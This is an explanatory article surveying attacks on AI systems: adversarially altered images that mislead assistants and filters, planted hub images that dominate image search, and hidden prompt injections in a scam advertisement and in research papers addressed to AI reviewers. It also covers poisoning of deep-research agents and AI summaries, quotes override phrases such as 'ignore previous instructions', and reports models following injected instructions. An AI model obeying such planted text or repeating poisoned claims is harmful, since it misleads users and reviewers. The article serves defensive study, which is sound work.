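The length of the answer can also affect whether the user notices the error. When the researchers altered a photograph of a box of the painkiller Tylenol so that the model would identify it as Roaccutane, Grok 4.2 warned against taking it in pregnancy but then mentioned Roaccutane, which could alert the user. When asked to answer in one sentence, Grok gave the false warning without the explanation.

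Text in the picture also limits the attack. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article fooled no models. Altering the whole screenshot fooled some, but not when they were asked what the article said. Letting an assistant search the web is of limited help, because Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

### Altered photographs after an upload

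Social networks process the pictures people upload, which can destroy small changes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* that Facebook shrinks pictures larger than 2,048 pixels, applies a filter that improves their appearance and compresses them as JPEG files. When they uploaded altered pictures and downloaded them again, one standard attack's success rate against an image classifier fell from 100% to 12%. That attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so a slight disturbance can undo it. Another attack's success rate fell from 98% to 45%.

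Liu and colleagues then trained a network to imitate Facebook's processing and optimised the pictures to work both with and without that processing. The two attacks now succeeded 70% and 93% of the time after an upload to Facebook. With the same pictures, the rates were only between 25% and 47% on the Chinese networks WeChat and QQ. These experiments used older classifiers, to which the researchers had full access, and very small changes, with the second attack moving each pixel value by only one level.

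Attacks on assistants use larger changes, which seem to survive processing better. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 50 pictures by up to 16 levels and measured how often GPT-5 described the target instead of the source. The attack succeeded 94% of the time without processing and 90% to 96% of the time after JPEG compression or resizing. Added noise or smoothing lowered the rate to between 56% and 68%. They also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand to the ordinary websites of three assistants, and 92% of the attacks worked. The same three assistants averaged 79% in the main test, so these 100 pictures may have been unusually effective.

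The ETH Zurich researchers ran some of their tests on X, where the pictures presumably went through the platform's normal processing. They also found that screenshots of altered pictures still misled reverse image search. But neither study compares success rates before and after an upload to a social network, as Liu and colleagues did for classifiers. Image-based jailbreaks seem more easily disrupted by processing. The method in *Seeing No Evil* (2026) jailbroke the open model Qwen-VL 92% of the time with unprocessed pictures but had a low success rate after JPEG compression or blurring.

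### Tests since May 2026

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's main test, published in October 2026, included a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. They altered 100 pictures without querying the models under attack, and 81% of the pictures misled Gemini, compared with 93% for GPT-5 and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude models had previously been harder to fool. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) includes a comparison with success rates of 85% on GPT-4o and 17% on Claude 3.5, and the same method reached only 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new attack did better partly because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy first covered parts of each picture and observed how an open model's description changed, which showed them where alterations would matter most.

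The high rates depend on fairly large changes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested a stronger version that sends 121 queries per picture to the model under attack:

| Largest change to a pixel value | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 levels | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 levels | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The success rates also depend on lenient scoring. An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the altered picture scored at least 0.3 for similarity to its description of the target. With a threshold of 0.7, the rates in the last row fall to 45%, 40% and 11%. Human judges mostly agreed with the lenient score, so the models probably described the target's main subject but missed many of its details. That would be enough to pass off a cheap watch as a luxury one, but perhaps not to support an elaborate false story.

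### When a small change is worth the trouble

Critics of research on tiny perturbations say that real attackers have easier options, and the visibly edited advertisements on Tieba and Weibo support this criticism. But when somebody asks Grok to check a photograph, the attacker wants to deceive that person, who can also see the photograph and would be suspicious of obvious damage. The attacker then has a good reason to keep the change small, as robustness researchers have long assumed.

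This reason applies to only three of the four aims. Someone who wants pornography to pass a filter can still use visible edits. Even someone spreading a lie has easier methods, such as faking a screenshot of Grok's answer. But with an altered photograph, Grok really does give the answer, so a doubtful reader who asks it the same question will probably get the same reply. It isn't clear whether attackers will find this worth the extra work. There seem to be no public reports so far of anyone using the method against an assistant outside research, and the ETH Zurich researchers discuss such attacks as something that might start to appear. They told xAI, the company behind Grok, about the weakness in February 2026 and had received no reply when they published. Their results do show that the attack is practical, which most work on small perturbations has not shown.

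### Why refusal training doesn't help

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the image generators in the ETH Zurich study refused every explicit picture in its original form. They accepted the altered versions because they processed them as pictures of toys, and a request for a cartoon of a teddy bear is harmless. More refusal training would not help unless it taught the models to refuse harmless requests like that one. Training a model to be honest would not help either, because it already answers honestly based on what it mistakes the picture for.

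Refusing a whole category of requests can block an attack, but it also removes a useful feature. When the researchers altered a screenshot of an article about a drug arrest so that models would recognise Musk in it, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone. But when given a similarly altered article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both named Musk in every attempt, although the text named Ahn.

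The underlying problem is the image encoder, and adversarial training has so far made encoders only partly robust. Even a model that resisted 95% of altered pictures would offer limited protection against someone who can test them in private. If 20 different versions each have an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The researchers therefore put more hope in changes to the systems around the model. An assistant could describe the picture before judging it, so that a user looking at worn-out shoes would notice if it described new Air Jordans. Cameras could cryptographically sign each photograph, which would reveal later changes, but only in signed photographs. Platforms could also show an assistant's answers about pictures to fewer people, or label them as possibly manipulated.

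## Images planted in a search index

Besides fooling a filter or an assistant, someone could get a picture in front of people by making a search engine show it to users who were looking for something else. Online shops and social networks let the public add pictures to their searchable collections. A seller whose photograph came first for "running shoes", "birthday present" and "garden chair" would get free advertising, even if every classifier labelled the photograph correctly.

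### How one picture can win several searches

An image search engine can use a model such as CLIP to compare a typed query with every picture in its collection. It ranks the pictures by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. For two embeddings a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

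Suppose three unrelated queries have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each has one genuine picture with a similarity of 0.3. An attacker plants a picture whose embedding points along the average of the three queries, (1, 1, 1)/√3. Its similarity to each query is

1/√3 ≈ 0.58

so it comes first in all three searches. It isn't a close match for any of the queries, but the genuine pictures are even further away.

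A similarity of 0.3 is realistic. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured an average of 0.311 between photographs and their own captions in ImageBind, a model that embeds text, pictures and sound. With n perpendicular queries, the planted picture's similarity to each would be 1/√n, so it could beat 0.3 for at most 11 of them. But real queries have a lot in common. Two random captions in ImageBind have an average similarity of 0.219. If every pair of queries were that similar, an embedding along their average would have a similarity to each of

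√((1 + 0.219(n − 1)) / n)

As n grows, this falls towards √0.219, or about 0.47, so it always stays above 0.3. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454 for real captions. So one picture could, in principle, score higher than the typical genuine match for thousands of queries.

### Why hubs exist without an attacker

A hub is an item that lies close to unusually many queries. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed that hubs arise naturally when embeddings contain many numbers. They generated 10,000 random points and listed the five nearest neighbours of each, so the average point appeared in five lists. No point appeared in more than about a dozen lists when each point had three numbers, but some appeared in several hundred when each had 100.

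*GICDM* (2026) explains this with Pythagoras' theorem. If each of a point's 100 numbers comes from a standard bell curve, nearly all points lie about 10 units from the centre, and the lines from the centre to any two of them are almost perpendicular. Two typical points are therefore about √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 units apart. A point only 8.6 units from the centre is about √(8.6² + 10²) ≈ 13.2 units from a typical point, so it tends to be among the nearest neighbours of more points than usual. Deleting the most central points doesn't help, because the next most central ones become hubs. Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near their centres.

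Natural hubs are only slightly more central than other items, since hardly anything lies at the centre. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found the same gap at the centre in collections of text embeddings. They divided each of three collections into more than 3,000 clusters and placed invented embeddings, equal to 1% of the collection, at the cluster centres. These took between 30% and 81% of the places in the top ten results, depending on the collection and the model. The attack assumes that the attacker can write embeddings directly into the database, whereas someone who can only upload photographs has to find one whose embedding falls near a centre.

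### One picture at the top of 21,000 searches

Zhang and colleagues found such pictures by optimisation. They started from an arbitrary picture x, took 100 sample queries and averaged their embeddings to get a target c. A program then searched for the change δ that solves

maximise cos(f(x + δ), c)

while no pixel value changes by more than 16 levels out of 255. Here f is the model's image encoder. The attacker has to know the encoder, but not the other pictures in the collection or the exact queries users will type. The same method works for sound, with a limit on how much the recording changes.

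In the main test, the collection was 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, and the queries were 25,000 captions. On ImageBind, one planted picture came first for an average of 21,136 queries, while the strongest natural hub came first for 102. The table shows the results for several models and kinds of search, averaged over 100 planted items, each tested alone:

| Search | Model | Planted item first | Planted item in top ten | Genuine item first, before | Genuine item first, after |
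|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to picture | ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 48.4% | 10.9% |
| Text to picture | OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 98.9% | 48.5% | 11.3% |
| Text to picture | OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 28.3% | 1.4% |
| Text to picture | AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 18.8% | 8.8% |
| Text to sound | ImageBind | 52.2% | 81.3% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Picture to picture | ImageBind | 5.5% | 87.7% | 59.2% | 55.7% |

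Users who look past the first result lose little. In the text-to-picture test on ImageBind, the share of queries with the genuine picture in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one planted picture pushes the others down by one place. The attack would do much more harm to an automatic system that uses only the top result.

Planted images were harder to get to the top of the results when the search started from a picture. The researchers suspect this is because ImageBind places pictures close to each other and far from text. Two random pictures have an average similarity of 0.292, compared with 0.014 for a random picture and a random text. A similarity high enough to outrank every other picture for a text query may therefore be ordinary for a picture query.

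This attacker has to move a picture towards a particular point, so blur and random noise would probably be of little use. They got pornographic advertisements past filters because those advertisers only had to move a picture away from what the filter recognised. The changes can also be small. With a limit of 8 levels, the planted picture still came first for 62.8% of queries, and raising the limit from 16 to 64 levels only increased the rate from 85.1% to 91.5%. A seller who wants an attractive product photograph has good reason to stay near the lower end of this range.

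### An unknown model or unknown queries

The attack is much less reliable against an unfamiliar model. Zhang and colleagues optimised pictures against three of their four models and tested them on the fourth. The pictures came first for about 77% of queries on ImageBind and 76% on OpenCLIP-ViT, but for no more than 0.2% on the other two. ImageBind's image encoder is essentially OpenCLIP-ViT's, so in both successful cases the pictures had been optimised against nearly the same encoder as the target's. Real attackers may have the same advantage, since only a few image encoders are popular. Zhang and colleagues also tried refining pictures by querying the target model up to 100,000 times, but the results came first for at most 5% of queries.

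The attack also works less well when the attacker guesses poorly what people will search for. When the sample queries were video captions instead of captions from MS COCO photographs, the planted picture came first for 35.8% of searches, and when they were captions about birds, the rate was 4.8%.

An advertiser may want to appear only in searches about one topic, since irrelevant results would attract complaints. For each of 100 words, such as "cars", the researchers made pictures aimed at the captions containing that word. These pictures ranked first for 28.6% of those captions and in the top ten for 61.7%, but in the top ten for only 0.7% of all captions. The researchers also sorted the captions into 1,000 groups by meaning. Pictures aimed at one group ranked first for every caption in it, but also for 8.6% of all captions. However, the researchers seem to have tested these pictures on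 the same captions they used to make them, whereas a real attacker would have to rank highly in searches whose wording they had never seen.

Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Poison once, fool many*. Their attacker knows the model and one way of phrasing a request, such as "Film about rising global temperatures", but the user might type "Climate change documentary on environmental impact" instead. The attacker therefore generates up to 15 variations of the phrase and optimises the picture to match all of them. The best variations usually came from entering the original phrase into the search engine and having a language model write captions for the pictures it returned.

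The table gives the share of searches in which the planted picture came first among 5,000 MS COCO photographs, with a limit of 8 levels:

| Model | Exact query known | One other phrasing known | Best result with variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT) | 100% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| CLIP (CNN) | 100% | 93.1% | 96.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 90.8% | 33.7% | 43.0% |

The variations add only 3 or 4 percentage points on CLIP because a picture made for one phrasing already works for most others. The wording matters much more on BLIP-2, a more accurate model. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 ties each picture more tightly to its description, so a small change of wording moves the query further from the planted picture. The best pictures still reached the top five in about 73% of searches on BLIP-2.

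The planted pictures rarely ranked first when the search engine used a scoring method the attacker hadn't prepared for. BLIP-2 can rank pictures by a matching score instead of cosine similarity. With this score, pictures made to maximise cosine similarity came first in less than 5% of searches, although the best still reached the top five in about 55%. The computing time is unlikely to deter attackers, because optimising a picture on a workstation took about 2 to 3 seconds for the CLIP models and 34 seconds for BLIP-2.

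### Defences that look for hubs

A search engine can lower the scores of items that match too many queries. Querybank normalisation, the defence Zhang and colleagues tested, keeps a bank of typical queries. When a suspected hub x comes first for a new query q, the engine replaces its similarity with

exp(β · cos(q, x)) / (exp(β · cos(b₁, x)) + … + exp(β · cos(bₖ, x)))

where b₁ to bₖ are the queries in the bank that are closest to x and β controls the strength of the correction. A picture that is close to many of these queries has a large denominator and drops down the ranking. On ImageBind, the defence reduced the share of queries for which the general-purpose planted picture came first from 85.1% to 0%. It even made ordinary searches slightly more accurate, because it also demotes natural hubs.

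The defense did little against pictures aimed at a topic. Pictures aimed at a word ranked first for 22.9% of their target captions, down from 28.6%. Those aimed at a group of similar captions ranked first for 95.3%, down from 100%. A bank of typical queries contains few about any one topic, so these pictures don't look unusually popular.

The defence also has to compare every new picture with the bank, which takes a lot of computation if users upload pictures all the time. If the engine does this once a day, a planted picture can stay at the top until the next check. With a version of the defence that needs less computation, the general-purpose picture reached the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the full version. The pictures in these tests had not been adapted to either version.

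Staff could instead review the most likely hubs by hand. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs thousands of sample queries and lists the items that appear in the results suspiciously often or for unusually varied subjects. Most of the researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products. In two collections of about 5,000 pictures, each with ten planted hubs, the ten items it ranked most suspicious included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten.

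Here too, pictures aimed at a topic were harder to find. The researchers added ten such pictures to a collection that also contained 15 harmless general-purpose hubs. The harmless hubs filled all ten places on the review list, so the program found none of the attacker's pictures. When it used only queries about the targeted topic, it found them all. A platform would have to scan many topics separately, with a review list for each, because it wouldn't know which one an attacker had chosen. The attackers in these tests did not try to avoid detection.

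### Sellers' photographs and live services

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) points out that a large shop can hardly photograph its whole catalogue, so it relies on pictures from sellers, who have a reason to alter them because they profit if their own products rank higher.

In *C3H*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied recommenders that use a language model to compare products by their pictures and descriptions. Their attacker is a seller who can edit only one listing and cannot test it on the recommender. The method uses public models to estimate which feature of the product is likely to stand out in both the text and the picture. It then moves the words for that feature to the front of the description and deletes less useful words, without adding new ones. It also makes small changes to the picture's framing or lighting.

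On one dataset, this raised the average share of users who had the product in their top 20 from 0% to about 27%. Editing the listing around a randomly chosen feature raised it to about 17%. The average covers only nine products, all of which the recommender had originally ranked poorly. The experiment also assumed the product was among the candidates the recommender was comparing, but in a real shop an earlier stage might have excluded it.

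Three content filters barely reduced the effect, and it's hard to see how they could, since an honest seller might also reorder a description or improve the lighting. A shop can't reasonably ban good presentation, though it could ban pixel changes that match no ordinary photo edit.

There seem to be no public reports of anyone using an adversarial hub to promote pictures on a live service. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they attacked an image-search application that the database company Pinecone had published as an example. The application used a private variant of CLIP, and they prepared their pictures on a public variant. The planted picture came first for 7.5% of searches and in the top five for 31.7%. But the application searched a standard collection of bird photographs, and it had no customers and no protections beyond its private model. The real-world cases Habler and colleagues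 list involve text documents planted for AI assistants, and security researchers carried out the main ones as demonstrations.

The lack of reports doesn't show that nobody has tried. People would quickly notice a picture that came first for every search, but they might miss one that appeared a little too often for "running shoes". Many shops probably also rank products by sales, clicks and reviews, which would limit what a seller gains from the picture alone. Fake reviews may be an easier way to get the same result.

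### Why a robust label doesn't protect a ranking

A classifier judges each picture separately, so if no change within a certain distance can stop it from labelling a photograph "shoe", that remains true whatever other people upload. A search engine, however, compares pictures with one another. In the example with three queries, the attacker leaves the genuine pictures and their embeddings unchanged, yet all three pictures fall to second place. Making them perfectly robust would not have prevented this.

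Hubs depend on this competition for places. Radovanović and colleagues note that they don't arise when a point's neighbours are all the points within a fixed distance, rather than the nearest five or ten. Perceptual hash matching uses a fixed distance, so whether an upload matches one banned picture doesn't depend on the other pictures in the bank.

A robust encoder can still help by limiting how much an attacker can raise a planted picture's similarity to a query. Suppose that no permitted change can raise it by more than 0.1. A photograph of a chocolate bar with a similarity of 0.01 to "running shoes" can then reach only 0.11, well below a genuine match at 0.31. But a photograph of a mediocre shoe that starts at 0.25 can reach 0.35 and rank first. A classifier would correctly label both this photograph and the genuine match "shoe", so the labels would not reveal the attack.

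The order is safe only if the best match leads every other picture by more than 0.1, which is rare in a shop with thousands of similar shoes. The attacker can also take many photographs of the product and start with the one that scores best.

Lazzaro and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP with adversarially trained image encoders. On the more robust one, the planted picture came first in less than 20% of searches, even with a limit of 16 levels. This is a large improvement, and Zhang and colleagues had doubted that such training would scale to realistic search models. But with the same limit, the planted picture still reached the top five in more than 40% of searches in one of the two collections. The planted pictures were also chosen at random, like the chocolate bar, so the test doesn't show how often a seller who starts with a relevant product would succeed.

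Compressing every picture as a JPEG also weakened the attack. In the Italian tests, light compression lowered search accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues had found that processing pictures made search considerably less accurate, but their average included harsher changes such as blur and altered perspective. Lazzaro and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the compression could allow for it, but they didn't test this.

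Training an encoder for robust rankings is harder than training a classifier. A classifier should still label the altered photograph of a shoe as "shoe". A search engine has to distinguish two shoes that differ only in the stitching, and Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit this sensitivity to small differences. The training data would have to specify which small differences should change the order of the results for queries that nobody has typed yet.

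## Web pages written to steer AI reviewers and AI search

An image search engine compares embeddings of photographs, but a language model processes the words on a page, so people can mislead it by writing text. They can write instructions, such as "approve this advertisement", or false information, such as a claim that a certain pill cures migraine. A model that repeats the false claim may still be doing what its developers asked, which was to summarise what it found, whereas a model that follows the instruction is no longer doing its task. Most available defences look for instructions, so they do little to stop false information.

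### A scam advertisement with 24 hidden messages

In December 2025, a web page was selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the page also contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some of the hidden text repeated the word "APPROVED" and said that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement.

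The scammer hid the attempts in different ways, including zero-size letters, white text on a white background and text assembled only after the page loaded. A reviewing system that strips out one kind of hidden text might still read another, and the scammer needs only one attempt to get through. Each attempt was labeled in the code with its technique, so the scammer may have been working through a list to see what worked.

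Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but it also says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker. The page is therefore good evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that protect against these attacks, which gives it a reason to make them sound serious. The report also gives inconsistent figures for attempts to get past moderation, which make up 9.5% of detected attacks in the text but 5.5% in the chart beside it.

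### Requests for praise in research papers

Some academics have hidden text in their papers to steer AI reviewers. Journals and conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers hand the work to a language model, often against the rules. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden text meant for such models, according to the AI Incident Database. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 of these papers on the preprint server arXiv. Nature separately counted 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

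Ten of the papers Lin found contained a request for a positive review, usually in white or microscopic letters. Three contained an instruction for the model to recommend acceptance, and another two contained both. The other three had an outline for the model to follow in its review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who use AI improperly. Lin replies that an author setting a real trap would ask for something that doesn't help them, such as a review of a different paper, whereas all 18 contained requests for praise. This answer is convincing, although the near-identical wording suggests some authors copied the text from others without much thought.

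These particular messages may have had very little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a prompt like those in the papers, which asked for a positive review with no negatives. The model mentioned negatives anyway, and it rated the paper highly both with and without the hidden text. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer had asked the model for critical comments.

More carefully written messages can work. In an experiment that Lin cites, they raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes further successes, and also reports that rewriting papers without adding instructions or changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Journals can hardly ban this method as they can hidden text, because that would mean banning authors from improving their prose.

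The true number of papers is probably higher than 18, because an author could hide the text in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Lin found no examples in published, peer-reviewed papers or on four other preprint servers.

### Instructions on 11,700 web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for such instructions, using 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. More than 3,000 of these came from targeted searches of two other databases. The 1.2 billion addresses yielded 9,676 affected pages, or about one in 124,000.

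About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers a server sends before the page. Authors had hidden many of the others with tricks like those in the glasses advertisement. When the researchers loaded the pages that were still online, they found only 236 instructions that a visitor could see.

Most of the instructions were written for reasons other than getting something approved. The largest group was meant to spoil an AI system's output, for example by demanding random numbers. Thousands more told AI companies to leave personal information or copyrighted text alone, or were meant to expose bots. Only 1,521, about a tenth, were meant to improve somebody's reputation by asking for a recommendation, a citation or a good review. Website operators placed 78% of all the instructions on their own sites, while visitors' comments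 and posts accounted for 1.4%. But the crawl leaves out most social media, where users have more reason to address a moderation model.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow these instructions by choosing 100 different ones and having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when given plain text, 1.1% when given the page's code and 0.2% when given the complete server response. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given plain text. Plain text removes the markup that shows a passage was hidden, so the instruction looks like an ordinary part of the page.

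The low rate for complete responses is less reassuring than it looks because more than a quarter of those runs failed, mainly on pages that were too long for some models. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

The 8% figure may also be too low for instructions that a model has read. Server headers don't appear in a page's plain text, so some of the plain-text runs probably contained no instruction to follow. The only task was to write a summary, in which a demand for random numbers is easy to ignore. An ad reviewer, however, has to approve or reject the advertisement, and a statement that it has already passed a check bears directly on that choice. The study doesn't show how often a model would make the wrong decision.

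Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a similar search of monthly web archives with 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google used phrase matching to find candidates, its Gemini model to classify them, and people to check the results. The search found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, warnings to crawlers, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most looked like the work of individual site owners, and few used the more advanced methods from published research.

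Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the starting number, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although it found the same templates on several sites.

### How a few pages come to decide an answer

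False information has a different route into a model's output. When someone asks an AI search assistant a question, a language model typically turns it into one or more search queries. A search engine returns pages, or short snippets from them, and the model writes an answer based on what it received. "Deep research" tools repeat this many times and produce a report with citations. The chance that a planted claim reaches the reader is

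P(claim in answer) = P(page retrieved) × P(claim used, given that the page was retrieved)

Both factors tend to be high when few pages cover a topic, because the search engine has little else to return and the model finds nothing that contradicts the claim. For example, an attacker who promotes a fictitious vacuum cleaner writes every page about it, whereas their page about a popular vacuum cleaner might compete with ten independent reviews.

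A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed that AI models would present an invented product, the Apollo-9, as real. The next day, a video maker repeated the trick with a different fake product. The models now identify the Apollo-9 as fake, probably because many articles online discuss the broadcast, but no such articles would exist for a newly invented product.

Answers on a topic with thousands of pages can also depend on just a few of them if the search engine keeps returning the same ones. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research tools. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the tools retrieved were on sites where the public can post, and more than half of those were on Reddit. One tool retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. An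 attacker who edits or comments on a page that comes up for many questions doesn't need to guess how users will phrase theirs.

### Thirteen words in a search result

For each topic, Zhang and colleagues chose the public page that a tool retrieved most often and wrote a recommendation, about 13 words long, for something that didn't exist. For questions about Mexican food near Austin, they recommended a fictional restaurant called Sol Azteca. Their program intercepted the search results and added the recommendation to the snippet from that page, so they didn't post anything online. If the search engine didn't return the page, the program left the results unchanged.

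| Research tool | Runs in which the planted text arrived | Reports that cited the page | Reports that named the invented item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% |

Co-STORM named the invented item about half the time when it received the text (30.7 ÷ 60.6 ≈ 51%). OmniThink did so 38% of the time, less often because it keeps only the passages most similar to the subject of each part of the report. Results also varied by topic. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company every time it received the text but never named an invented cryptocurrency, perhaps because the model tends to avoid unknown investments.

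The snippet test assumes that the 25 or so words a search engine shows from a page include the attacker's comment, but they might not. The researchers therefore also gave the tools whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three threads per topic. These words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the tools retrieved, and the invented item still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

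After an early version of the study came out, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks, and changed their rules. The researchers then tested 460 questions based on posts in such groups. In 46 of its reports, or 10%, Co-STORM recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

Real attacks could succeed less often than these did. Moderators might delete the comment before a search engine records it, and all three tools used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial tools without putting false information on the live web, but they counted the sources those tools cite for the same 176 questions. Public posting sites supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's tool. OpenAI's tool may therefore be much harder to reach this way, although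 it could read pages that it doesn't cite.

### Marketing, invented medicine and a president with rabies

Companies already pay for help getting into AI answers, a service known as generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as adding statistics and quotations to a page. But BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes self-serving blog posts that led chatbots to give false answers, and *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a GEO network already in operation. Robbie Ford, a researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that whether to call the practice poisoning or a brand campaign depends on one's perspective.

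The same techniques can spread dangerous claims. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that researchers at Lasso Security used them to get a fabricated medical claim into AI answers from a normal-looking website with no hidden instructions. The success rate reached 98% in some cases. Lasso has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI security, and a maximum doesn't show the typical rate, but the finding fits what Zhang and colleagues observed.

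The best-known case on a live service is DuckDuckGo's false report of Donald Trump's death, which began as a joke. In June 2026, members of the Reddit group r/poisonai (AdNews calls it r/poison) posted that JD Vance had bitten Trump and given him rabies. One post gave Vance's age as 205. When users asked whether the president was dead, DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the story and gave the date as 7 June. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that the feature also reported Vance's death.

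The summary apparently picked up the story partly through another website, WKNA49, which had rewritten the joke as a news report. Futurism, which first reported on the summary, found that it cited wkna49.com and abcnews.com, according to the AI Incident Database. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but the blog post *When the Internet Lies to AI* calls it a fake local news site, which seems more likely given what the site published. The blog post also lists Reddit posts and unrelated content among the summary's sources.

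Trump is one of the most written-about people in the world, but hardly any honest journalist had written about whether he had rabies. An error like this can therefore occur even when a subject has millions of good sources, if few of them address the specific question.

DuckDuckGo's summary no longer repeats the claim. There seems to be no count of how many people saw it, and anyone who read the original posts would have known they were jokes. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is clearly satire. That rule is reasonable for human readers, but it doesn't protect a model that receives the claim without the jokes around it.

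### Russian propaganda or a shortage of other sources

Governments have more to gain from such errors than a group of pranksters does. The Pravda network of about 150 websites republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspect that the material is meant for search engines and AI models.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They found that 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable.

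The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard included leading questions and requests from a pretend propagandist to write up the false claim. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October 2025 that the type of question can matter. About 18% of the answers to its 300 questions about the war in Ukraine referred to Russian state-linked sources, but only about a tenth of the answers to neutral questions did. It is a problem if a chatbot writes propaganda on request, but that doesn't show that the network has changed what chatbots tell other users.

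Alyukov and colleagues argue that the references mostly reflect "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little. In their tests, chatbots tended to cite Pravda sites when the question was narrow and better sources were scarce. This explanation is more convincing for most of the references, because otherwise the network's enormous output would have influenced answers on well-covered subjects too.

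It doesn't show that the network is harmless, however. Someone who wants to influence AI answers has good reason to publish on neglected subjects, and a false answer misleads the reader whether or not anyone planned it. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. If the voids are the main problem, blocking the network would leave them open to the next publisher, while more reliable reporting on those subjects would help against any publisher. The tests also used 2025 models and couldn't establish whether a claim came from a search or from training data.

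### Why defences against instructions let false claims through

Developers try to stop a model from confusing its instructions with the text it is reading. One method, called spotlighting, marks web content as untrusted before the model processes it. Developers also train models to give less authority to instructions from a web page than to those from the developer or the user. For research papers, Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a file with the text that software reads from an image of the page. White letters on a white background appear in the file but not in the image, so a difference suggests hidden text.

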